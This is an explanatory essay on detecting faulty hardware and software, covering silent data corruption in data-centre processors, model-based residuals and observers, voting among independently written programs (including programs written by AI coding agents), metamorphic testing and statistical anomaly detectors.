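Test messages can show that a service answers promptly, but not that the processor calculated the answer correctly. In 2021 both Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, reported that some processors in their data centres made calculation errors. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes "mercurial" cores, where a core is one of the units in a processor that execute instructions. These processors had passed the manufacturer's tests, but occasionally a core produced a wrong result, often with no other symptom. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

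Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes how engineers found one such machine after rows went missing from the output of a data-processing program. The program ran many tasks in parallel and failed only occasionally. When engineers ran one task at a time, core 59 failed consistently on certain data values. It always computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. It correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵², so a test that used only that calculation would have missed the fault.

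In *Veritas*, Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) explain that a fault in a processor's circuits for decoding and scheduling instructions usually crashes the program. Error-correcting codes often protect the memory inside the processor, but arithmetic units usually have little or no such protection, because checks would slow them down. Floating-point units, which handle numbers with fractions, mostly process data and rarely decide which instruction comes next. A program can therefore run to the end on a defective floating-point unit and output a wrong number.

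Data centres look for these processors partly by running calculations with known answers. Meta (2025) tests machines during maintenance with a tool called Fleetscanner, which takes 45 to 60 days to cover the fleet. Another tool, Ripple, runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet within days. A third, Hardware Sentinel, looks for program errors that cluster on one core instead of running tests. Meta reports that it outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

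Google uses a similar clue. Software bugs cause many crashes, so a single crash is weak evidence of a faulty processor. Crashes in many different functions on one core are more suspicious, because a bug tends to crash the same function on many cores. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the rule, in which a core is suspect if, within 30 days, at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes occur on it, with at least five crashes in three or more different functions. Further tests confirmed silent corruption in more than 70% of the cases Google found this way. Fewer than 10% were false alarms, and the rest remained undecided.

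Mitra and colleagues report how Google found the defective machines among one widely used type of server. Each row includes only machines that the methods in the rows above it had missed, so each method's share depends partly on its place in the order.

| Method | Share of defective machines found | Machines per million |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 12% | 479 |
| Tests after deployment | 29% | 1,099 |
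| Crash records and other suspicious events | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks built into important services | 10% | 393 |

Google estimates that, across all types of chip, about 5,000 per million have manufacturing defects that the manufacturer's tests missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million cause silent corruption, with a range of 318 to 1,857 across 11 platforms. Meta and Chatzopoulos et al. also put the rate of silent corruption at about one chip in a thousand. Google's count is a lower bound because it omits defective chips that pass every test. Several times, new discoveries slowed and the tests seemed thorough, until further testing exposed many more defective chips. Google rescreens its whole fleet whenever a substantially better test becomes available.

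Processors known to cause silent corruption gave wrong outputs at a median rate of 820,000 per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. If all 1,000 such chips in a fleet of a million erred at that rate, they would produce about 20 wrong outputs a day. Such rare errors are hard to reproduce elsewhere. Google sends fewer than a tenth of its defective chips back for analysis, choosing those that look most instructive, and the manufacturers could find nothing wrong with 36% of the chips returned. Another 29% failed tests they had previously passed, which suggests that they deteriorated in use and that a single test before deployment could not have caught them.

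How visible a defect is also depends on the wrong value it produces. Meta describes this in AI training, where thousands of chips continually exchange results. If a faulty calculation produces something that is not a valid number, the error spreads through later calculations and can halt the whole cluster, so operators notice quickly. If it produces a plausible but wrong number, the other chips use it as if it were correct. Training then appears to continue, but the model does not improve, and the effect may take weeks or months to show.

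*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measurement that can catch such errors earlier. The tool modifies an ordinary program so that it executes an instruction twice on the same inputs and compares the results. A defective core may not repeat its mistake, because the processor's state changes between the two executions and many defects cause errors only in particular states. Comparing individual instructions also catches errors that later calculations would hide, for instance by multiplying a wrong value by zero.

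They used the method to check more than 3,000 Google servers that were already suspect or known to be defective, and detected 100 defective ones. Because the servers were not a random sample, this result can't be used to estimate the defect rate of the fleet. Comparing checks within the same programs is a fairer measure, and there the new checks found 39% more defective servers than checks on the final output. Only one of the servers they analysed produced errors in tests of a single instruction. The others produced errors only when running longer sequences, in some cases whole programs, so short tests would have missed almost all of the servers analysed.

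The method cannot detect an error if the core always gives the same wrong answer for the same inputs, because both executions agree. Vavelidou and colleagues accept this limit because the manufacturer's tests are more likely to catch such errors, which appear whenever a test uses the inputs that trigger them. To catch one that those tests miss, the observer needs a correct answer from a source other than the defective core.

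## Comparing the system with a model of correct operation

An engineer who knows how quickly a heated tank loses heat and how much the heater adds can calculate what the thermometer should read. Comparing this with the actual reading can reveal some faults that would otherwise need a second thermometer to detect. *Multimode Diagnosis for Switched Affine Systems with Noisy Measurement* (2021) credits Beard with proposing in 1971 that such calculations could replace duplicate hardware.

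### State observers

In the first tank example, each prediction started from the latest reading, so a wrong reading led to a wrong prediction. An engineer could instead ignore the readings and calculate every temperature from the starting value. But a wrong starting value would then distort the predictions for a long time, because the error shrinks by only a tenth at each step.

A state observer is an algorithm that compromises between the two. It calculates the next temperature from its own estimate and corrects the result by a fraction of the residual. For the tank, with a fraction of 0.4,

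r = measurement − estimate

estimate(next) = 0.9 × estimate + u + 0.4r.

Let e be the true temperature minus the estimate. The true temperature follows x(next) = 0.9x + u, and subtracting the equation for the estimate gives

e(next) = 0.9e − 0.4r.

If the thermometer is accurate, r equals e, so e(next) = 0.5e. The gap between the water's temperature and the estimate halves at every step, whatever the starting guess, and so does the residual. Both therefore approach zero. Larger systems use the same equations with matrices in place of the numbers. *Active Fault Tolerant Control of Grid-Connected DER* (2018) applies them to small power sources connected to the grid. The designer chooses the correction factors so that any gap shrinks to zero, and the residual then vanishes as long as there is no fault.

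If the thermometer starts to read 1 degree high, the residual becomes e + 1, so e(next) = 0.5e − 0.4. Starting from e = 0, the residuals are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and they settle at 0.2. If instead the thermometer is accurate but sunlight, which the equation leaves out, adds 1 degree per step, e(next) = 0.5e + 1. The residuals are then 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and they settle at 2.

The pattern therefore helps the observer tell a bad sensor from a bad process. A biased thermometer changes the reading at once, so the residual starts at its largest value. With extra heat, the residual starts at zero and grows, because the heat has to build up in the water. The observer needs to see the beginning, because extra heat of only 0.1 degrees per step also gives a residual that settles at 0.2 and raises the reading by 1 degree in the end. Even the beginning can be misleading if the readings scatter. A jug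 of hot water that warms the tank by 1 degree all at once gives residuals of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which are then hard to tell from those of a biased thermometer.

The example also shows that the estimator partly absorbs the fault. The residual shrinks to 0.2 degrees because the estimate has moved 0.8 degrees towards the false reading, but the thermometer is still wrong by one degree. An observer who starts looking late may notice nothing unusual, and anyone who relies on the estimate will be using a temperature that is off by 0.8 degrees.

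The size of the correction determines how much of the fault the estimate absorbs:

| Correction factor | Residuals if the thermometer reads 1 degree high | Residuals with 1 degree of extra heat per step | Share of a wrong starting guess left after 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, staying at 1 | 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71, settling at 10 | 59% |
| 0.4 | 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, settling at 0.2 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, settling at 2 | 3% |
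| 0.9 | 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, staying at 0.1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, staying at 1 | 0% |

With a factor of 0, the algorithm does not use the readings, and with 0.9 it restarts from each reading, as in the first tank example. A small factor keeps faults visible for longer, but it also prolongs the effects of wrong starting guesses and mistakes in the equation.

### Kalman filters and parity relations

A Kalman filter is a state observer that calculates its correction factor from the amount of random scatter. Let Q be the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the random disturbances to the water temperature at each step, and R the variance of the thermometer's random errors. The filter finds the variance P of the gap e from

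P = 0.81P + Q − 0.81P² / (P + R)

and sets the correction factor to 0.9P / (P + R). With Q = 0.022 and R = 0.05, P is 0.04 and the factor is 0.4, the value used above. A noisier thermometer would lead to a smaller factor, since its readings would deserve less trust.

The filter also gives the variance of the residual for a healthy tank, P + R = 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. The first residual from the biased thermometer, 1, is 3.3 standard deviations from zero, which is rare in a healthy tank. The later value of 0.2 is well within the normal scatter. For a system with several measurements, *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (2024) combines the residuals into one score, weighted by their expected scatter, and compares it with a threshold. These calculations are only as accurate as the estimates of Q and R.

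Parity relations do without an estimate. They are equations that contain only measured values and known inputs and that hold as long as the system is healthy. For the tank,

p(next) = measurement(next) − 0.9 × measurement − u

should be zero apart from scatter. This is the residual from the last row of the table. The state observer's residual contains the same information, since its equations can be rearranged to give

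r(next) = 0.5r + p(next).

The state observer thus adds up the parity residuals and halves the weight of old ones at each step. The biased thermometer's parity residuals of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 become 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) states more generally that all observer-based residuals have a common form and differ only in how they filter it. The paper credits the parity method to Willsky (1976) and notes that it uses only a limited window of recent inputs and outputs.

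An engineer can also combine parity relations so that a known kind of disturbance cancels out. Steady sunlight adds the same amount to p at every step, so it doesn't affect the change in p from one step to the next, which can serve as a new residual. If the thermometer starts reading 1 degree high, this residual becomes 1, then −0.9, and then stays at 0. Cancelling the sunlight therefore also removes most of the evidence of a constant bias. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) derives the conditions under which a residual can be unaffected by disturbances and still respond to faults. The conditions are stricter if the residual must also show the size of the fault.

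### Finding out which part is faulty

An observer with more than one measurement can follow the effects of a fault through the system. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) bases its method on the fact that a process fault changes a quantity and everything that depends on it, while a sensor fault changes only the recorded value.

Suppose water flows from the tank through a pipe that has its own thermometer, and the tank thermometer reads 3 degrees too high for the heater setting. If the pipe is also 3 degrees warmer than usual, the water really is warmer, but if the pipe is at its usual temperature, the tank thermometer is probably faulty. Extra heat could also have warmed the tank while something else cooled the pipe by exactly the right amount, but that would require two faults, and Suhr and colleagues prefer the explanation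 that needs fewer.

This doesn't work for a quantity that influences no other measurement. Suhr and colleagues show that the two kinds of fault can then be indistinguishable even with unlimited data. They can be told apart in the tank with one thermometer only because the water's temperature at one step affects its temperature at the next. The method also assumes that the readings do not influence the process. This assumption is false when a thermostat controls the heater, because a thermometer that reads too high makes the thermostat turn the heater down, and the water actually gets colder.

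The method was tested on 5,000 records of New York taxi trips. One record gave a distance of 9.4 miles for a trip of 0.2 minutes, which would require a speed of 2,820 miles per hour. The fare was $2.50 and the trip started and ended at almost the same place, so the method attributed the anomaly to the recorded distance. In another record, a trip of 1.8 miles cost $52. The tip and the total were consistent with the fare, so the method attributed the anomaly to a change in how the fare was set. The fare had been set differently because $52 was the flat fare for trips to or from JFK airport. The method had correctly found where the departure from the usual pattern began, but nothing had malfunctioned.

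### When the model is wrong

Ideally, a residual would be zero when the system is healthy and nonzero when it is not. *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) describes the aim as no false alarms and no missed faults. *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (2022) points out that the residual is never exactly zero in a real system, because nobody can measure all the disturbances. The paper applies parity relations to the accelerating cavities of an X-ray laser, for which a good physical model was available, and then tests the residuals statistically.

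Model errors are harder to handle than random scatter because they do not average out. Suppose a healthy tank keeps 0.89 of its excess warmth at each step, but the state observer's equation uses 0.9. With the heater set to 2, the water settles at 2 / 0.11 ≈ 18.2 degrees above ambient, which is within the permitted range, but the residual settles at −0.36. With the heater set to 5, the residual settles at −0.91. Only the heater setting has changed, but the larger residual makes the tank appear to have a larger fault.

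In *On-line Alert Systems for Production Plants* (2006), Nielsen and Jensen modelled the normal operation of a coal-fired power plant because its engineers could not describe the possible faults well enough to model them. They fitted the model to records of normal operation at 90 to 100% of full load and used it to calculate a score that rose when the sensor readings were inconsistent with each other. When a pipe that delivered coal became clogged, the score crossed its alarm level at observation 1,136. According to the plant's own information, the fault began between observations 1,100 and 1,144. The score had also fluctuated earlier, when the plant briefly reduced its load to 84%, which was outside the range the model covered. The method attributed the clogged pipe to the sensor for water in the coal, because the model had no variable for a clogged pipe and the method could only identify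 the reading that fitted worst.

One response is to make no judgement outside the conditions the model covers. Cholette, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Monitoring of Complex Systems of Interacting Dynamic Systems*, divide an engine's operation into regions and give each its own detector. If the current conditions are too far from every region, no detector runs. This prevents false alarms in unfamiliar conditions, but a fault that appears there goes unnoticed. They tested the approach on simulated car engines.

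Robust methods keep the detector running but make it less sensitive to the errors in the model that the engineer expects. If the retained share of warmth may be wrong by up to 0.01, the residual of a healthy tank can settle up to 0.02 times the temperature away from zero. The observer can therefore tolerate residuals up to 0.4 at 20 degrees and 0.9 at 45 degrees. But the observer will then miss the biased thermometer, whose residual settles at 0.2, unless it detects the bias in the first steps.

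Set-membership methods replace the single prediction with the whole range of values that a healthy system could produce. Suppose people open the door now and then, so that the tank keeps between 0.88 and 0.92 of its excess warmth at each step, and the thermometer is never wrong by more than 0.1 degrees. After a reading of 20 with the heater at 2, the next reading must lie between

0.88 × 19.9 + 2 − 0.1 ≈ 19.41 and 0.92 × 20.1 + 2 + 0.1 ≈ 20.59.

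If the heater has lost half its power, the next reading is 19. No healthy tank could produce this reading, so the method raises an alarm, which cannot be false as long as the assumed limits are correct. If the heater has lost only 15% of its power, the next reading is 19.7, which is within the range. The water eventually settles at 17 degrees, a degree below the permitted minimum, but the method still raises no alarm because a healthy heater in a permanent draught could produce the same readings. Assuming that the retained share never falls below 0.89 would allow the method to detect the weak heater, since the water in a healthy tank could then never cool from 20 degrees to below 18.2, but it would also cause a false alarm whenever somebody left the door open for long enough.

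In this example, a simple temperature check would have caught the weak heater when the water fell below 18 degrees. A model can give earlier warning, but the observer still needs to check whether the system meets the requirement.

### Voting among copies

An observer who has no good model can run several copies of a system and compare their results. If two copies disagree, the observer knows that something is wrong but not which copy is at fault. That may be enough if the system can stop safely. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system that ran two different programs and turned the signals red if their results differed.

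With three copies, a majority vote lets the system carry on. If each copy gives a wrong answer with probability p, and the copies fail independently, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.001, the majority fails in about 3 cases in a million, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a single copy. But suppose a tenth of each copy's failures come from a fault that all three share, which engineers call a common-mode fault. Then all three are wrong together in at least 1 case in 10,000, and the majority fails about 34 times as often as the formula predicts.

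Identical copies of a program share its design faults, so a vote among them cannot expose those faults. N-version programming therefore uses versions that separate teams write from the same specification. Its advocates assumed that these versions would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with students at two American universities, who wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that they had tested thoroughly.

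Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave a correct result in 99% of cases. Yet in 1,255 cases two or more programs failed, and in two of those cases eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the rates observed, there would have been only about 127 cases in which two or more failed.

Programmers made similar mistakes in the difficult parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but can give different answers when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the angle at the chosen point either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, since they had revised it after an earlier experiment. The common faults appeared in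 programs from both universities.

The experiment used one problem, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but not that it was useless. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it.

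Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish that programs fail independently in the most critical systems, where the required failure rates are extremely low. If two programs are allowed to fail together only once in a billion hours, for example, an observer would expect to wait about 114,000 years to see one joint failure.

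Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the same specification, and 48 of the 69 programs they requested passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The same mistake appeared in programs from different AI systems and in different programming languages.

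Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting did much less about the mistakes that many programs shared.

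A larger study by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found similar results. They collected solutions to 224 programming problems from 12 language models. Voting among five solutions raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, voting gave only 24% of the possible gain. Solutions also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where a second solution would be most useful as a check. Changing the wording of the request made almost no difference, so an observer who wants solutions with different mistakes should at least use different models.

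### Checking software against stated rules

Observers can also use a program's requirements as the reference, so they don't need a second program that does the same job. In run-time verification, a monitor checks a program's actions against stated rules while the program runs. A rule for the tank's control program might be that whenever the water falls below 18 degrees, the heater must come on within two steps. The monitor only has to count the steps during which the water has been too cold and the heater off. If the count goes above two, the program has broken the rule.

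The wording of a rule determines whether a monitor can detect a violation. If the rule requires only that the heater come on eventually, no record of finite length can prove a violation, because the heater may still come on later. A silent computer on a network whose delays have no limit poses the same problem, and a deadline solves both. A monitor can also check only what actually happens. If the water never falls below 18 degrees, the program never violates the rule, even if the code for turning on the heater is broken.

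A monitor may check results as well as actions. Manuel Blum proposed program checkers, separate programs that examine another program's output during normal use. Chen, Cheung and Yiu explain in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) that if the checker rejects an output, the output is certainly wrong, but acceptance does not prove that it is right. Blum required the checker to be faster than the program it checks, which limits what it can examine. A checker for a sorting program can quickly confirm that the numbers in the output are in ascending order. But a program that returned only zeros would pass that check, so the checker must also confirm that the output contains the original numbers. Chen and colleagues say that confirming this with certainty takes too long. A randomised check is faster but has some probability of error.

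### When nobody knows the right answer

A test oracle is a method of deciding whether a program's output is correct. Some programs have none, which software testers call the oracle problem. *GenMorph* (2023) describes this as one of the main obstacles to fully automatic testing, since computers have become good at generating inputs but still need a way to judge the results. Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a large network. It is easy to check that the route exists and add up its length, but much harder to show that no other route is shorter.

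Comparing a program's answers with those of a second program helps only if the two do not share a fault. Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing, which instead compares several answers from the same program. The tester may not know the right answer to any one question, but often knows how the answers to related questions should be connected. For example, if every road in a road network has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives two different distances, at least one of them is wrong.

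In general, let f be the program, g a change to its input X, and h the change that this should cause in its output. The tester checks whether

f(g(X)) = h(f(X)).

*Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) uses this form in proposing a way to find such relations automatically for an ocean model. In a simpler case, a simulation of the heated tank, doubling the heater input should double the number of degrees above ambient at which the water settles.

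*Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the method with a program that calculates sines. The program gives sin(28°) = 0.4695, and few people could say whether this is right. But adding 360 degrees to an angle does not change its sine, so the program should give the same answer for 388°. Suppose it converts angles to radians and reduces large ones by subtracting 6.28 instead of 2π (about 6.2832). It then gives sin(388°) = 0.4723. Both answers look plausible, but because they differ, the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without looking up the correct value.

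A small difference between the two answers could also come from rounding, so the tester has to allow some tolerance. The choice of relation matters too. The sine of −x is always minus the sine of x, but a test of this relation would miss the fault if the program reduced negative angles in the same faulty way. Using more relations helps, but even a program that satisfies many of them can be badly wrong. *PSALM* (2025) describes a relation that connects the results of five runs:

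sin(x + y) = sin(x) sin(90° − y) + sin(y) sin(90° − x).

A program that returned 0 for every angle would satisfy this relation and both of the others. To catch it, the tester needs at least one angle whose sine is known, such as 90°, for which the answer should be 1.

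## Learning normal behaviour from records

A company that wants to detect fraud in film rentals can learn how honest customers behave from their records, since no equation predicts how people rent films. Holst, Ekman and Gillblad (2004), in *Deviation Detection of Industrial Processes*, describe a detector of this kind for a pay-per-view service, from a project with the telecoms company TeliaSonera. They fitted a statistical model to records of honest customers, including the number of films ordered and billed and the amount of network traffic, and tested it on other honest customers and three kinds of fraud. The model detected almost all of the billing fraud and illegal redistribution, and most of the subscription fraud.

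A detector could also learn from examples of faults, but these are hard to get. Faults are rare, and as Holst and colleagues point out, nobody can foresee every kind. A detector trained only on billing fraud has no basis for recognising illegal redistribution. Somebody also has to label the examples. Gabel (2013), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large Datacenters*, notes that for computer services this requires experts on the service to inspect the records by hand, and to start again when the service changes.

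### Hotelling's T-squared

Suppose the owner of the heated tank has no equation for it, but has recorded the heater input and the water temperature on many days with different heater settings. To put both quantities on the same scale, the owner subtracts each quantity's average from its measurements and divides by its standard deviation. The results are x for the heater input and y for the temperature, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Because a higher input makes the water warmer, x and y rise and fall together, with a correlation of, say, 0.9.

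In a healthy tank, the sum x + y varies a lot and the difference x − y varies little:

- variance of x + y = 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8
- variance of x − y = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2

The sum and the difference are uncorrelated, so the observer can square each one, divide it by its own variance, and add the results. This gives Hotelling's T-squared, named after the statistician Harold Hotelling:

T² = (x + y)² / 3.8 + (x − y)² / 0.2.

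On a day when both measurements are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the reading is (1.5, 1.5) and T² = 9 / 3.8 ≈ 2.4. If the input is 1.5 above average but the temperature is 1.5 below, the reading is (1.5, −1.5) and T² = 9 / 0.2 = 45. If the two measurements follow a normal distribution, T² in a healthy tank exceeds a value t with probability e^(−t/2). The limit that 99% of healthy readings stay below is therefore −2 ln 0.01 ≈ 9.2, which puts (1.5, 1.5) well within the limit and (1.5, −1.5) far outside it.

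Neither measurement alone would have raised an alarm, since about 13% of healthy readings lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the average. The combination is suspicious because the heater is working harder than usual while the water is colder than usual, as would happen if the insulation had worsened. The owner has learned the relation between the two measurements from the records alone, without the equation an engineer would have used.

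With more measurements the formula becomes T² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m), where z is the list of readings, m the list of their averages, and S the matrix of their variances and covariances. The observer has to estimate m and S from the records, and the estimates are poor when there are few records. For two measurements and only 20 records, the 99% limit on T² is about 13.3, compared with 9.2 if m and S were known exactly.

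T-squared assumes that healthy readings form a single cluster around their average. If the tank has one setting for day and another for night, a reading halfway between the two gets the lowest possible score, even though a healthy tank never stays there.

### Principal components, autoencoders and isolation forests

A machine with hundreds of sensors usually has far fewer processes driving their readings, so many of the readings are nearly redundant. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses this redundancy.

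1. Standardise the measurements, as for T-squared.
2. Find the direction in which the records vary most, called the first principal component. The second component is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.
3. Keep the first few components and drop the others.
4. Describe a new reading only by its position along the components kept, and turn this description back into a full set of measurements. The result is the reconstruction.
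5. Take the squared distance between the reading and its reconstruction as the anomaly score.

For the tank, the first component is the line x = y, which accounts for 95% of the variation. The reading (1.5, −1.5) is far from this line. Its reconstruction is (0, 0) and its score is 4.5, compared with an average of 0.1 for healthy readings. The reading (1.5, 1.5) lies on the line, so its reconstruction is exact and its score is 0.

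The method assumes that healthy readings lie close to a line, plane or other flat surface and that faults move them off it, but some faults leave them on it. A reading of (15, 15) is also on the line x = y and scores 0, although its T-squared is 237. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that for any distance, there is a perfectly reconstructed reading at least that far from every record. An observer can guard against this by also scoring how far a reading lies along the components kept. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes a version of PCA that combines scores from major and minor components.

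Autoencoders extend the idea to curved surfaces. An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves: an encoder that compresses a reading into a few numbers, and a decoder that expands these into a reconstruction. Training adjusts both halves to reconstruct healthy records as accurately as possible. The observer assumes that the network will reconstruct faulty readings badly because it was not trained on them.

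Bouman and Heskes show that this assumption can fail too. If all healthy readings lie on the line x = y, a simple autoencoder learns to reconstruct points on that line accurately, including points far beyond the last healthy reading. They found similar regions of near-perfect reconstruction with more complicated artificial data and with real images. A network can also learn to copy its input, which makes the reconstruction error close to zero for every reading. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) notes that this is possible in theory even for linear models. Bouman and Heskes cite work showing that a narrow enough middle layer prevents copying, but the failures they found occurred even with narrow middle layers.

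An isolation forest detects anomalies by measuring how easily random cuts separate a record from the rest, without reconstructing the record. The algorithm picks a measurement at random, splits the records at a random value of that measurement, and repeats this within each part until every record is alone. The number of cuts needed to isolate a record is its path length. The observer builds many such trees and averages each record's path length across them. *Finding Time Series Anomalies using Granular-ball Vector Data Description* (2025) explains that a shorter path means a more likely anomaly. Suppose twenty temperatures range from 19 to 21 degrees and one is 30. A random first cut between 19 and 30 has a 9 in 11 chance of falling above 21, which isolates the 30-degree reading immediately.

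An isolation forest relies on anomalies being few and lying apart from the other readings. Each cut uses only one measurement, so no single cut can isolate (1.5, −1.5) from a large set of healthy readings, some of which have a higher x and some a lower y. Isolating it takes at least two well-placed cuts, so its forest score stands out less than its T-squared score.

### Simple methods against foundation models

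More elaborate detectors have not clearly displaced these methods. *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (Alves, Martins and colleagues, 2026) compared PCA with OmniAnomaly, a widely used neural network, on records from 28 servers, with 100 runs for each server. The two performed about equally well. PCA could even outperform OmniAnomaly when they were scored without "point adjustment", a convention that credits a detector with a whole anomalous stretch if it flags any moment of it. Results varied widely between servers.

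In a results table in *PaAno* (2026), PCA ranks third with a score of 0.31, where 1 is perfect. The second-place method scores 0.40, and isolation forests score 0.20. On another measure in the same table, PCA ranks eleventh. Such rankings also deserve some caution because *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) found test sets in which over half the data counted as anomalous.

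Foundation models for time series are neural networks trained on huge, varied collections of recordings to predict or reconstruct almost any series. An observer can apply one to a new machine without training it on that machine's records, which is attractive when few records exist. But *Time Series Foundational Models* (2024) found that statistical and ordinary deep-learning models consistently outperformed them on data from sources that included factories, servers and a Mars mission.

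Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Normality Constraint Learning*, suggest that this happens because a model that has learned a great many patterns can predict or reconstruct anomalies nearly as well as normal behaviour, so its errors no longer separate the two. They leave the model unchanged and run a few normal stretches of the new machine's recording through it. They then find the main directions of variation in the model's internal description of these stretches, using the same calculation that underlies PCA, and train a small extra module to push new data towards them. This makes the output resemble normal behaviour more closely, so anomalies stand out again. They report consistent improvements across several families of models.

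Some developers instead train foundation models specifically for detection, as in *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), which uses synthetic data. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model trained on poor artificial anomalies may learn to recognise those and miss real ones, so developers must again foresee what faults will look like. Their remedy avoids this problem but needs a few records of the particular machine.

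### Comparing a machine with its peers

Past records are a poor guide when the workload keeps changing. Suppose eight servers share a workload. In the afternoon, seven of them answer in about 50 milliseconds and the eighth in 65. During the evening rush, the seven take 90 milliseconds and the eighth 117. A reference learned from the afternoon's records would make all eight look faulty in the evening. Comparing each server with the group's median at the same moment shows that the eighth is slow both times.

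Gabel used this approach to find latent faults, meaning unusual behaviour that has not yet caused a failure but may do so. Data centres already collect hundreds of counters per machine, such as processor use or the number of database queries. The method discards counters whose normal level differs from machine to machine, then looks for machines whose remaining counters deviate from those of their peers. In trials on large working services, latent faults preceded over 20% of machine failures, though sudden events such as power cuts give no such warning. Most of the faults that the two main tests detected became failures several days later. The service was updated twice during one 60-day trial, and the detector soon recovered both times. Flagged machines also stayed suspicious after they moved to other services and workloads, which suggests that the problem lay in the machines.

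Large AI training jobs suit this method because thousands of processors do nearly identical work. *Minder* (2024) describes a detector for a company where such jobs had about two hardware or software faults a day. No single measurement reveals every fault, and behaviour that is abnormal in one job can be normal in another. Minder therefore flags a machine that stays different from the others in the same job for some time.

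Peer comparison relies on most machines being healthy at any given moment. If an update slows all eight servers equally, comparing them will not expose the slowdown. Comparing gas ranges of one model would likewise miss a defect that makes all of them scorch the floor.

### Improbable readings and wrong ones

All these detectors flag readings that are far from the usual, but a less probable reading is not necessarily more likely to be wrong. On a continuous scale, the probability of any exact value is zero, so observers use probability density, the probability per unit of the scale, and treat low density as a sign of an anomaly.

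A well-known experiment put this idea in doubt. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model to estimate the density of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers. The model assigned the house numbers a higher density than new photographs of animals and vehicles. On average it needed 2.389 bits per pixel value to encode a house number, against 3.464 for an animal or vehicle, and fewer bits mean a higher density. Each image has 3,072 such values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of model did the same. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to animals and vehicles.

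Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result partly to the house-number images varying less. The same thing can happen with ordinary sensors. Suppose a machine has 100 independent sensors with normally distributed readings. The probability density is highest when every sensor shows exactly its average, which makes T² = 0. But in a healthy machine T² is about 100, with a standard deviation of 14, so a T² of 0 practically never occurs. If it does, somebody might have replaced the live signal with a stored average. An observer who raises an alarm only when T² is too high would miss the replacement.

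An observer could therefore also treat readings whose density is too high as suspicious. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that this does not solve the underlying problem, which is that density depends on the coordinates used to express the readings. Their argument applies even if the observer knows the density exactly.

Take a measurement x with a standard normal distribution. Its density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.0044 at x = 3, so the second value looks 90 times as unusual. Now replace each reading by u, the share of healthy readings that lie below it. This turns 0 into 0.5 and 3 into 0.99865. No information is lost, since anyone can convert u back into x. When coordinates change, the new density is the old one divided by the rate at which u changes with x. Here that rate is the old density itself, so

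density of u = density of x / density of x = 1.

The new density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, and no reading is more unusual than any other.

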